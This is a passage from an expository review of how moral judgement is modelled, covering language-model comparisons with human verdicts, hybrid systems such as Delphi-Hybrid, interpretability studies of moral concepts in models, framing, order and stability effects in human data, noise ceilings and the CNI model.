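Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the stories. People's willingness to break the rule rose by 12.2 points when family was involved, 10.5 points when the story described suffering and 8.3 points when it stressed the greater good. The greater good had the largest effect on most models. The table shows the best-matching model from each of six developers. Its second column gives the number of stories on which the model and most people gave the same kind of answer (break the rule, keep it, or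 undecided). The remaining columns show how well the model's shifts from story to story correlated with people's.

| Model | Same kind of answer | Greater good | Suffering | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 of 20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 of 20 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
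| Qwen3 8B | 9 of 20 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 7 of 20 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small and fairly old model, agreed with people least often but had the highest correlations for two of the three changes. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreement on the original stories does not imply agreement about what should change a verdict. The distinction is sound, but the survey is too small to rank the models. With 20 stories, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only three of the 18 correlations do.

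The human data are also noisy. Each person saw only one version of each story, so about 33 people judged each version if the researchers divided them evenly. With groups of that size, the measured shift for a single story could easily be off by 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Even a perfect model of people's judgements would correlate poorly with these measurements, so the low correlations are weak evidence that the models respond to different features from people.

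### Language models as readers of stories

A language model can also do the interpretation that explicit models of moral judgement leave to people. In Mikhail's moral grammar, someone has to decide which events belong on the path to the goal, and in HERA, a programmer has to build a causal model by hand. A language model could score the story's features, and an explicit rule could then use those scores to give the verdict.

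In 2023, Joseph Kwon, Sydney Levine and Joshua Tenenbaum used a language model to estimate the morally relevant features of each story in Jin and colleagues' collection about exceptions to moral rules. A simple, readable model then combined the estimates to predict people's verdicts. Its predictions were more accurate than those made by asking a language model for the verdicts directly. The method also makes errors easier to trace, because a researcher can check whether the language model estimated a feature wrongly or the simple model gave it the wrong weight.

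Jiang and colleagues built a more elaborate mixture called Delphi-Hybrid. For "shooting a bear to save your child", it works roughly as follows:

1. It splits the situation into "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and generates paraphrases of the whole.
2. Delphi judges the original situation, the parts and the paraphrases.
3. A second language model lists likely motives and consequences. Rules drawn from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral principles, such as "do not kill", turn these into further judgements.
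4. The program marks pairs of judgements that conflict and decides which judgements to keep.
5. The majority among the remaining judgements settles the verdict.

In the fourth step, the program maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

where xᵢ is 1 if it keeps judgement i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is that judgement's weight. The second sum covers the conflicting pairs, and xᵢⱼ is 1 unless the program keeps both members of the pair. Dropping a judgement therefore costs its weight but gains 1 for each conflict that this removes. Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other judgements have a weight of 1. It takes at least four conflicts with other retained judgements before dropping one of these weightier verdicts clearly pays.

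Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi on extreme questions from the public website, such as those about genocide, and 2.0 per cent less accurate on the Norm Bank. The explicit rules seem to help where there were few training examples and reduce accuracy where there were many. The principles' weights came from trial and error, so they are not evidence of how strongly people hold those principles.

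These mixed designs help turn a story into the features that a rule needs, but they do not determine which features or which rule to use. The closeness problem also remains, since a programmer must decide whether the harm in Footbridge is the collision or the death.

The language model's reading of a story may also be biased. A model that has learned that people condemn the push in Footbridge might label the harm as intended for that reason. The rule would then appear to derive a verdict that had already influenced the reading. Researchers can guard against this by using new stories and asking narrow factual questions, such as whether the five would have lived if the side track had been empty.

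The means principle requires distinguishing means from side effects, and older models had trouble with this. Fränken and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably keep the two apart when it wrote both versions of a story in one response, so they had to request the versions separately and check them by hand. A newer model may well do better, but a researcher should measure how accurately it makes this distinction before trusting any rule that depends on it.

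### Moral concepts inside the models

Researchers cannot tell how a language model reaches its verdicts from the verdicts alone, but they can examine and alter the numbers it computes as it processes a text. These numbers form long lists that differ from layer to layer. Researchers look for patterns in them, called directions, that distinguish one kind of text from another. They can then add or remove a direction and see whether the model's answer changes.

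Much of this research uses moral foundations theory, which holds that morality rests on several separate concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each of these five concerns in 14 models. They found all five in models trained only to predict text, before any training as chatbots. Further training strengthened some directions and weakened others.

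Adding the direction for a moral concern changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about that concern in a regular way in 68 of 70 tests, so the directions can affect what a model outputs. But some directions only weakly separated real Reddit posts about their concern from other posts. Yu and colleagues counted a direction as successful if a post about its concern scored higher than another post at least 55 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50.

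*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared such directions in three small models, adding liberty as a sixth concern. The moral directions overlapped but remained distinct. Their average similarity was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts.

The six concerns did not fall into the two groups that the theory predicts, one about protecting individuals and the other about holding groups together. Even if they had, the test could have given only weak evidence for the theory, because six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a perfect match would arise by chance one time in ten. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that the overlap might reflect emotional content in general rather than morality.

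Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this kind of alternative with minimal pairs. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, asks for an evaluation and contains the word "morally", so a part of the model that affects the answer could be responding to any of the three. The researchers therefore wrote pairs of phrases that differ morally and others that differ in prudence, manners, craftsmanship or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 remained.

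The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each of 14 models, they identified the ten heads that most affected moral answers. They copied each head's output from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how far the answer moved. When the prompt contained the relevant cue word, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect in moral and non-moral evaluations (a ratio of 1.00). Without the cue word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the ten heads also eliminated 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts in a separate set of stories, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

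These heads are therefore important to moral verdicts but not specific to morality. Many smaller patterns that looked moral turned out to respond mainly to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues expose the same kind of confound that makes Switch and Footbridge a poor test of the means principle.

The models distinguished morality from other standards. When the researchers asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the models' top choice matched the human raters' on 81 to 92 per cent of prompts. But removing the direction for morality, or swapping it for another standard's, weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested. A model can evidently contain information about a moral category but make little use of it when producing a verdict.

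Simply finding active units with moral labels is even weaker evidence. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded one model's activity on 54 moral prompts, using descriptions of its individual units written by another AI system. About 5 per cent of the units listed had descriptions related to ethics. These ethics-related units ranked higher in trolley cases than in other prompts, but Dasdan and colleagues note that neither their number nor their rank shows how much they contribute to the model's answer.

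The same study varied the trolley's switching mechanism and the identities of the people, but the choice was always between five lives and one. The model recommended intervening in 19 of 31 cases, recommended against it in one and gave no definite recommendation in 11. A rule based only on the number of lives would have given the same answer every time. However, the model gave only one response per case, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

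None of these studies looked for the means principle. Concepts such as "harm" or "care" are only parts of a rule, which also specifies how they combine. To find the means principle in a model, researchers would first need a direction that distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect in many unrelated stories, without relying on phrases such as "as a means to". They could then add this direction while the model reads Man-in-Front. If the model follows the means principle, it should treat the case like Loop and approve less often. Adding the direction should have little effect on a story in which nobody is harmed.

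Such an experiment would nearly answer Quine's question about which rule guides behaviour, at least for the model. It would be weaker evidence about people, because a model that learned from their writing could reach the same verdicts by a different rule, like the pupils of Quine's two Danish schools.

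## How can a model be tested against unstable intuitions?

Researchers test a model of moral judgement by comparing its verdicts with people's, but people may judge the same act differently when the wording changes, when the question follows a different case, or when they are asked again a week later. A disagreement may therefore mean that the model is wrong or that people's answers are unreliable. If the model agrees with people, it may have learned the effects of wording and order along with whatever rule they use.

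### Wording

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The two choices differ only in wording, yet 72 per cent of the first group took the certain option, compared with 22 per cent of the second.

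In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 framing experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. When different people read each wording, the standardised difference between their verdicts was 0.50. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the journals, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 0.22. Feltz and May's figure for the means effect without contact, also from separate groups, was 0.41. A change of wording may therefore shift verdicts about as much as the feature researchers are trying to study.

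Careful minimal pairs reduce this problem by using the same words in both stories. Most of the results that McDonald and colleagues pooled came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so the size of the effect in trolley cases is less certain. Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. The two descriptions would then state different facts, and a good model should treat them differently.

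### The order of the cases

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave trolley cases to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Footbridge or Trapdoor, in random order, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| Case | Average when it came first | Average when it came second |
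|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Ratings of the second case shifted towards those of the first, and ratings of Switch shifted most. The gap between Footbridge and Switch is 2.3 points using the ratings each received when it came first, but 1.0 using those from when it came second. A model fitted to the first set of ratings would give more than twice as much weight to whatever separates the two cases than one fitted to the second.

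Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and think about how they might respond to other versions of the story. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much. Expertise did not help either. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases alike when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports similar results from an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with figures of 54 and 73 per cent for philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) reports that later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers.

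The 2015 experiment did not replicate the earlier finding that philosophers endorse the doctrine of double effect more often after reading Switch first. This time, 59 per cent endorsed it after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second. But only 66 of the philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original ones and had not heard of such research, which is too few to settle the matter.

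Researchers can avoid order effects by using only the first case each person judges, as Hauser and colleagues did for their main comparison in 2007, but then they cannot see how one person judges two cases. Alternatively, they can try to explain the order effect. A rule that applies to each case separately predicts no such effect, so a model of the mental process needs another component, such as a wish to be consistent with one's last answer.

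### Asking the same person again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of them came up twice in every session. Of the participants, 404 completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

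On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient. In an earlier, smaller study, some of the same researchers asked fewer than 50 participants the same questions in ten sessions.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were more days apart. Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so two models would differ somewhat even if the person had not changed. But this error should be about as large after one day as after ten, so the decline suggests that some people's priorities shifted.

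When people change a moral judgement, it matters whether they have changed their minds or are just wavering. If they have thought of a better reason, the new answer is arguably the more considered one. Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) describes a study in which people judged the same dilemmas three times, about a week apart. Changes between the first and second occasions tended not to last until the third. People who said they had thought more about a dilemma, or discussed it with someone, accounted for only a small proportion of the changes. These results suggest that most of the changes were wavering.

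### Imagined and real choices

People may also act differently from how they say they would when given a story. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 students a cage of five mice and a cage with one. After 20 seconds, a machine would give the five a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. The machine did not actually shock any mice. Another 83 students only read about this choice. According to ScienceAlert, 66 per cent of them said they would press the button. Students who faced real mice were about half as likely to let the five be shocked as those who only read about the choice.

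Students' earlier answers to ten imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice. Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the combined data from both groups and found that people who favoured the greater good in the imaginary dilemmas were more likely to press the button, with no sign that the link was weaker for real mice. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, replied that the group with real mice alone was large enough to give a 97 per cent chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imaginary version. Both points can be right, because the link may exist for real mice but be weaker.

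Later experiments support that reading. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 people decided whether two volunteers would receive a painful shock or a third would receive it instead. Answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered ordinary trolley problems four or five years earlier and gave them a version in which other people's one-dollar bonuses were at stake. Those who had consistently saved the greater number in the earlier problems were more likely to do so again. Although the stakes were tiny, a link that lasts for years is hard to attribute to mood.

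About a third of the participants in the experiments with human volunteers changed their decision when they faced the same choice a second time. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, says that many wanted to share out the pain, since some of the volunteers had already suffered. These participants were responding to a change in the facts, unlike people who waver over who should get a kidney. A rule that counts only the number of people shocked would not capture their reason.

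These experiments are limited as tests of a theory of judgement. A person may press a button while thinking it wrong, so a model of permissibility could be correct and still predict behaviour badly. The experiments also all resemble Switch, so their results are not evidence for or against the means principle.

### How well could a perfect model do?

People's answers to the same question vary, so even a model that had captured their rule exactly would not match every answer. The best fit that any model could reach is called the noise ceiling. To calculate it, researchers first need the reliability of the answers, which is the correlation between two rounds of answers to the same questions.

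Suppose a person's ratings of many stories have a variance of 100. Of this, 64 comes from stable differences in how the person sees the stories and 36 from random wavering. The reliability is 64/100, or 0.64. A perfect model would predict the stable part and nothing else. Its correlation with the actual ratings would be

64 / (√64 × √100) = 0.8

which is the square root of the reliability. A model that reached 0.78 would have almost nothing left to explain, although the same figure would leave plenty to explain if the ceiling were 0.99.

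Averaging several people's ratings raises the ceiling. If 50 people share the same stable view and their ratings vary randomly and independently around it, the random variance of their average rating is 36/50, or 0.72, and the ceiling is above 0.99. This is one reason why correlations with average ratings, such as the 0.97 for the 2015 model of inferred intention, are much higher than any model could achieve with one person's answers.

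For yes/no answers, a model's accuracy can be no higher than the rate at which people give their usual answer. In the kidney study, a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would have been right about 94 per cent of the time on the pair people answered most consistently and 80 per cent on the pair they answered least consistently.

Answers can be untrustworthy even when the ceiling is high. If every participant read Footbridge before Switch, their verdicts on Switch would all be harsher than usual. The participants might still agree closely with one another and give the same answers a week later. Reliability would then be high, and a model would have to reproduce the order effect to reach the ceiling.

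### A model that fits the average and nobody

Imagine that half of a group always saves the greater number, and the other half never allows harm as a means.

| | Switch | Man-in-Front | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Second half | allow | allow | forbid | forbid |
| Average approval | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A model could assume that everyone has the same weak objection to harm as a means, so that each person allows it half the time. This model predicts all four averages exactly, but it is wrong about every person in the group. Collecting more averages of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

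The model can be tested by asking people about Loop twice. If the model is right, each verdict is like a coin toss, so only half of them would give the same verdict both times, whereas everyone in the imagined group would. Comparing each person's verdicts on Loop and Footbridge would also work, since the two would always match in the imagined group but only half the time under the model.

McDonald and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from their results whether new wording changes everyone's judgements a little or a few people's a lot, because most of their experiments gave each person only one wording.

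One remedy is to fit a model to each person. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3-D*, describe experiments in which people could earn extra money by giving someone else extra electric shocks. If Δm is the extra money and Δs the number of extra shocks, the value of the more harmful option is

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

and the probability of choosing it is 1/(1 + e^(−βV)). The number κ measures how much a person dislikes causing pain, and β measures how consistently the person chooses. For example, take an offer of 10 units of money for 5 shocks, with β at 1. Someone with a κ of 0.5 values the offer at 2.5 and accepts it 92 per cent of the time, whereas someone with a κ of 0.8 values it at −2 and accepts it 12 per cent of the time.

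The researchers estimated κ from each person's choices, then asked the same people how much they blamed others who had made such choices. A person's own κ helped to predict how strongly pain and profit affected the blame they assigned. This is a harder test than matching an average, because an estimate based on a person's choices has to predict the same person's judgements.

In the kidney study, models trained on one person's answers predicted that person's held-out answers better than a single model trained on everyone's. This difference may partly reflect the type of model used, because the shared model was a small language model and the individual ones were not. Even the individual models made more mistakes about people whose judgements were unstable. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and priorities both shifted than for people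 whose answers and priorities both stayed stable.

### When is an awkward answer a performance error?

A theory becomes untestable if the only sign of a performance error is that the answer disagrees with the theory, so its defenders need other evidence of the error. Before they see the answers, researchers can decide to exclude people who fail a comprehension check or answer in under four seconds. They can also remove the supposed cause of the error and see whether the answers change. If haste makes people allow the turn in Loop, people who have to wait before answering should allow it less often.

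By this standard, the random changes from week to week are good candidates for performance errors, since they do not last and people seldom give reasons for them. Order effects are harder to dismiss. Order still affected the philosophers in the 2015 experiment, even though they had time, training and a warning to consider other versions, which is close to what Rawls meant by conditions for considered judgement.

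The size and direction of the disagreement also limit what errors can explain. Suppose everyone has a rule that forbids both Footbridge and Loop, and those who allow them have made a mistake. In the large replication by Klein and colleagues, 17 per cent allowed Footbridge and 53 per cent allowed Loop, so people would have to make mistakes about three times as often in Loop. They might do so if Loop is harder to follow, but random mistakes can only move a unanimous verdict towards an even split, not past it. With thousands of participants, chance would not readily explain a figure as far above half as 53 per cent. Defending the rule therefore requires evidence that people make a particular mistake that leads them to allow the turn, such as overlooking that the track loops back.

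A milder problem arises when researchers choose whom to exclude after seeing the results. This choice can greatly affect the findings, as it did for the Southern group in the 45-country study by Bago and colleagues. Reporting the results under several exclusion rules, as they did, lets readers judge how much the choice affects them.

### Tests that a wrong model would fail

Many rules in this field, including Mikhail's, came partly from the cases that theorists then used to support them. A rule chosen this way can fit those cases by chance. A rule that gives random answers has a 1 in 64 chance of getting six yes/no cases right. If a theorist tries 100 such rules, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one will get all six right. That rule would still have only a 1 in 64 chance of getting six new cases right.

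New cases should differ in structure, not just in detail. Holding back a whole family of cases is a harder test than holding back a random half of the data, as Kleiman-Weiner did. A researcher could fit a model to versions of Switch and then, without adjusting it, use it to predict people's verdicts on Loop, Man-in-Front and Footbridge.

It also helps to choose cases where rival models make different predictions, preferably very different ones. If one model predicts 55 per cent approval and another 50, it takes about 1,600 participants for the gap to be four times the likely sampling error. If they predict 70 and 40 per cent, about 45 participants are enough. A promising case is the bystander in Loop who wrongly thinks the side track is a dead end, because the means ban and the absent-victim rule give different verdicts on her action.

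Before applying a model to people, researchers can check it on artificial data. They simulate people with known values, such as a κ of 0.5, and check whether fitting the model to the simulated answers recovers those values. If it doesn't, the values estimated for real people mean little. A model can pass this test and still be wrong about people, so it also helps to simulate people who follow a different rule and see whether the model fits their answers just as well.

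### The CNI model

The dispute over the CNI model shows why these tests matter. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the model in 2017 because the same answer to an ordinary dilemma can have several explanations. Someone who refuses to push the man in Footbridge may care little about the number of deaths, care a great deal about the norm against killing, or prefer to do nothing. CNI stands for consequences, norms and inaction.

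To separate these motives, each dilemma comes in four versions. The act either breaks a norm, as when an officer tortures a suspect, or upholds one, as when he stops a colleague from doing so. It also does either more good than harm or more harm than good. The model assumes that a person answers as follows:

1. With probability C, the person chooses whatever has the better consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, the person follows the norm.
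3. Otherwise, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

The probabilities of acting are shown below, where R = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The numbers are for an invented person with C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5.

| | Act breaks a norm | Act upholds a norm |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | C + R = 0.4 | C + (1 − C)N + R = 0.8 |
| More harm than good | R = 0.2 | (1 − C)N + R = 0.6 |

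Researchers calculate C, N and I from the four observed probabilities. The difference between the rows gives C, the difference between the columns gives (1 − C)N, and what remains gives I. The model requires the difference between the rows to be the same in both columns, so it fails if the two differences don't match. This is the only check the data allow, because the model has three adjustable numbers and there are only four observations.

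In 2020 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin raised several objections to the model. One concerns the bottom left of the table, where acting breaks a norm and does more harm than good. The model attributes every decision to act there to the third step, as if the person had no moral reason to act. Baron and Goodwin argued that many participants may instead disagree with the researchers about which norm applies or which outcome is better. They also argued that a bias towards inaction helps to explain why people obey norms against harm (the action principle is one such norm), so the bias should not count as a separate motive.

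They also questioned the order of the steps. If people consult norms before consequences, the invented person's answers give an N of 0.4 and a C of 0.33, and the model fits equally well. The choice of order can affect comparisons between groups. Suppose a second group's columns differ by 0.5 instead of 0.4, but its rows still differ by 0.2. If consequences come first, both groups have a C of 0.2. If norms come first, the second group has a C of 0.4 compared with 0.33 for the first, so it appears to care more about consequences as well as norms.

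Gawronski and colleagues replied that Baron and Goodwin had misunderstood the model and had not used it in their reanalyses. They said the main findings hold under different versions of the model when the data are analysed properly. This answers the worry about particular findings, but it does not show that people go through these steps in this order, or in any order.

Artificial data show two further difficulties. The original set has only six dilemmas in each version, so a simple estimate of the invented person's C would typically be off by about 0.18, nearly as much as the true value of 0.2. Estimates for large groups are much steadier, but they can hide differences between people. If half the group considers only consequences and the other half only norms, the model fits perfectly with a C of 0.5 and an N of 1. Those values describe people who each switch between consequences and norms,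 even though nobody in the group does so.

Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer later added an option to skip the question, which gave them more information from each participant. This let them test the model's assumption that C, N and I stay the same across the four versions, and they found that the assumption is false. The model may still be a useful summary of how groups differ, but it is doubtful that its three numbers measure three mental processes.

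### Could there be no rule to find?

Each of these tests assumes that some rule produces people's judgements. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends moral particularism, the view that morality does not depend on rules. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. Pleasure usually makes an act better, but a torturer's pleasure makes it worse. A feature can also stop mattering. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if I learn that you stole it from a library. Dancy concludes that no finite list of principles will cover every case, and that a competent person judges each case by seeing how its features combine.

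Bostyn similarly concludes from his experiments that morality "is not easily captured in a fixed set of rules". But the participants who changed their minds to share out the pain were arguably following a fairness rule that takes the past into account.

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn to judge without principles. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini tried this by training a small network on short descriptions of killing and letting die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The descriptions included who did what to whom, with what motive and with what result. The network received no moral rules, but it could classify many cases outside its training set.

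Guarini agreed with Dancy that people might classify cases without consulting principles, but thought that principles best explain how people reclassify them. Someone who comes to doubt a verdict often looks for a similar case with the opposite verdict, asks how the two cases differ, and considers whether that difference should matter. The answer is at least a rough general principle.

A network trained without stated rules may still have learned a rule. Its fixed weights are a finite procedure for turning descriptions into verdicts, even if nobody can put that procedure into words. Particularists can reply that a procedure nobody could state or use as a reason is not what philosophers mean by a moral principle. Even if they are right, the kind of unstated rule that psychologists look for could still exist.

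Dancy's examples do not rule out a finite list of rules either, because a rule can contain conditions. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it" covers the case of the stolen book. But particularists expect the exceptions never to run out. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that people learn to use words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in much the same way. They argue that this would be impossible if right acts had no pattern in common.

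Data can help answer the narrower question of whether a short list of factors is enough to predict people's verdicts. In the Moral Machine data, a readable model with a modest number of added factors became as accurate as a neural network, so there seemed to be few exceptions left to find, at least within one simple game. A similar result across many kinds of story would be strong evidence against particularism as an account of how people judge. Particularism would look more plausible if each new kind of story kept requiring new exceptions and the readable models stayed well below the noise ceiling. Without an estimate of that ceiling, researchers couldn't tell whether a model's errors came from missing exceptions or from people's inconsistency.
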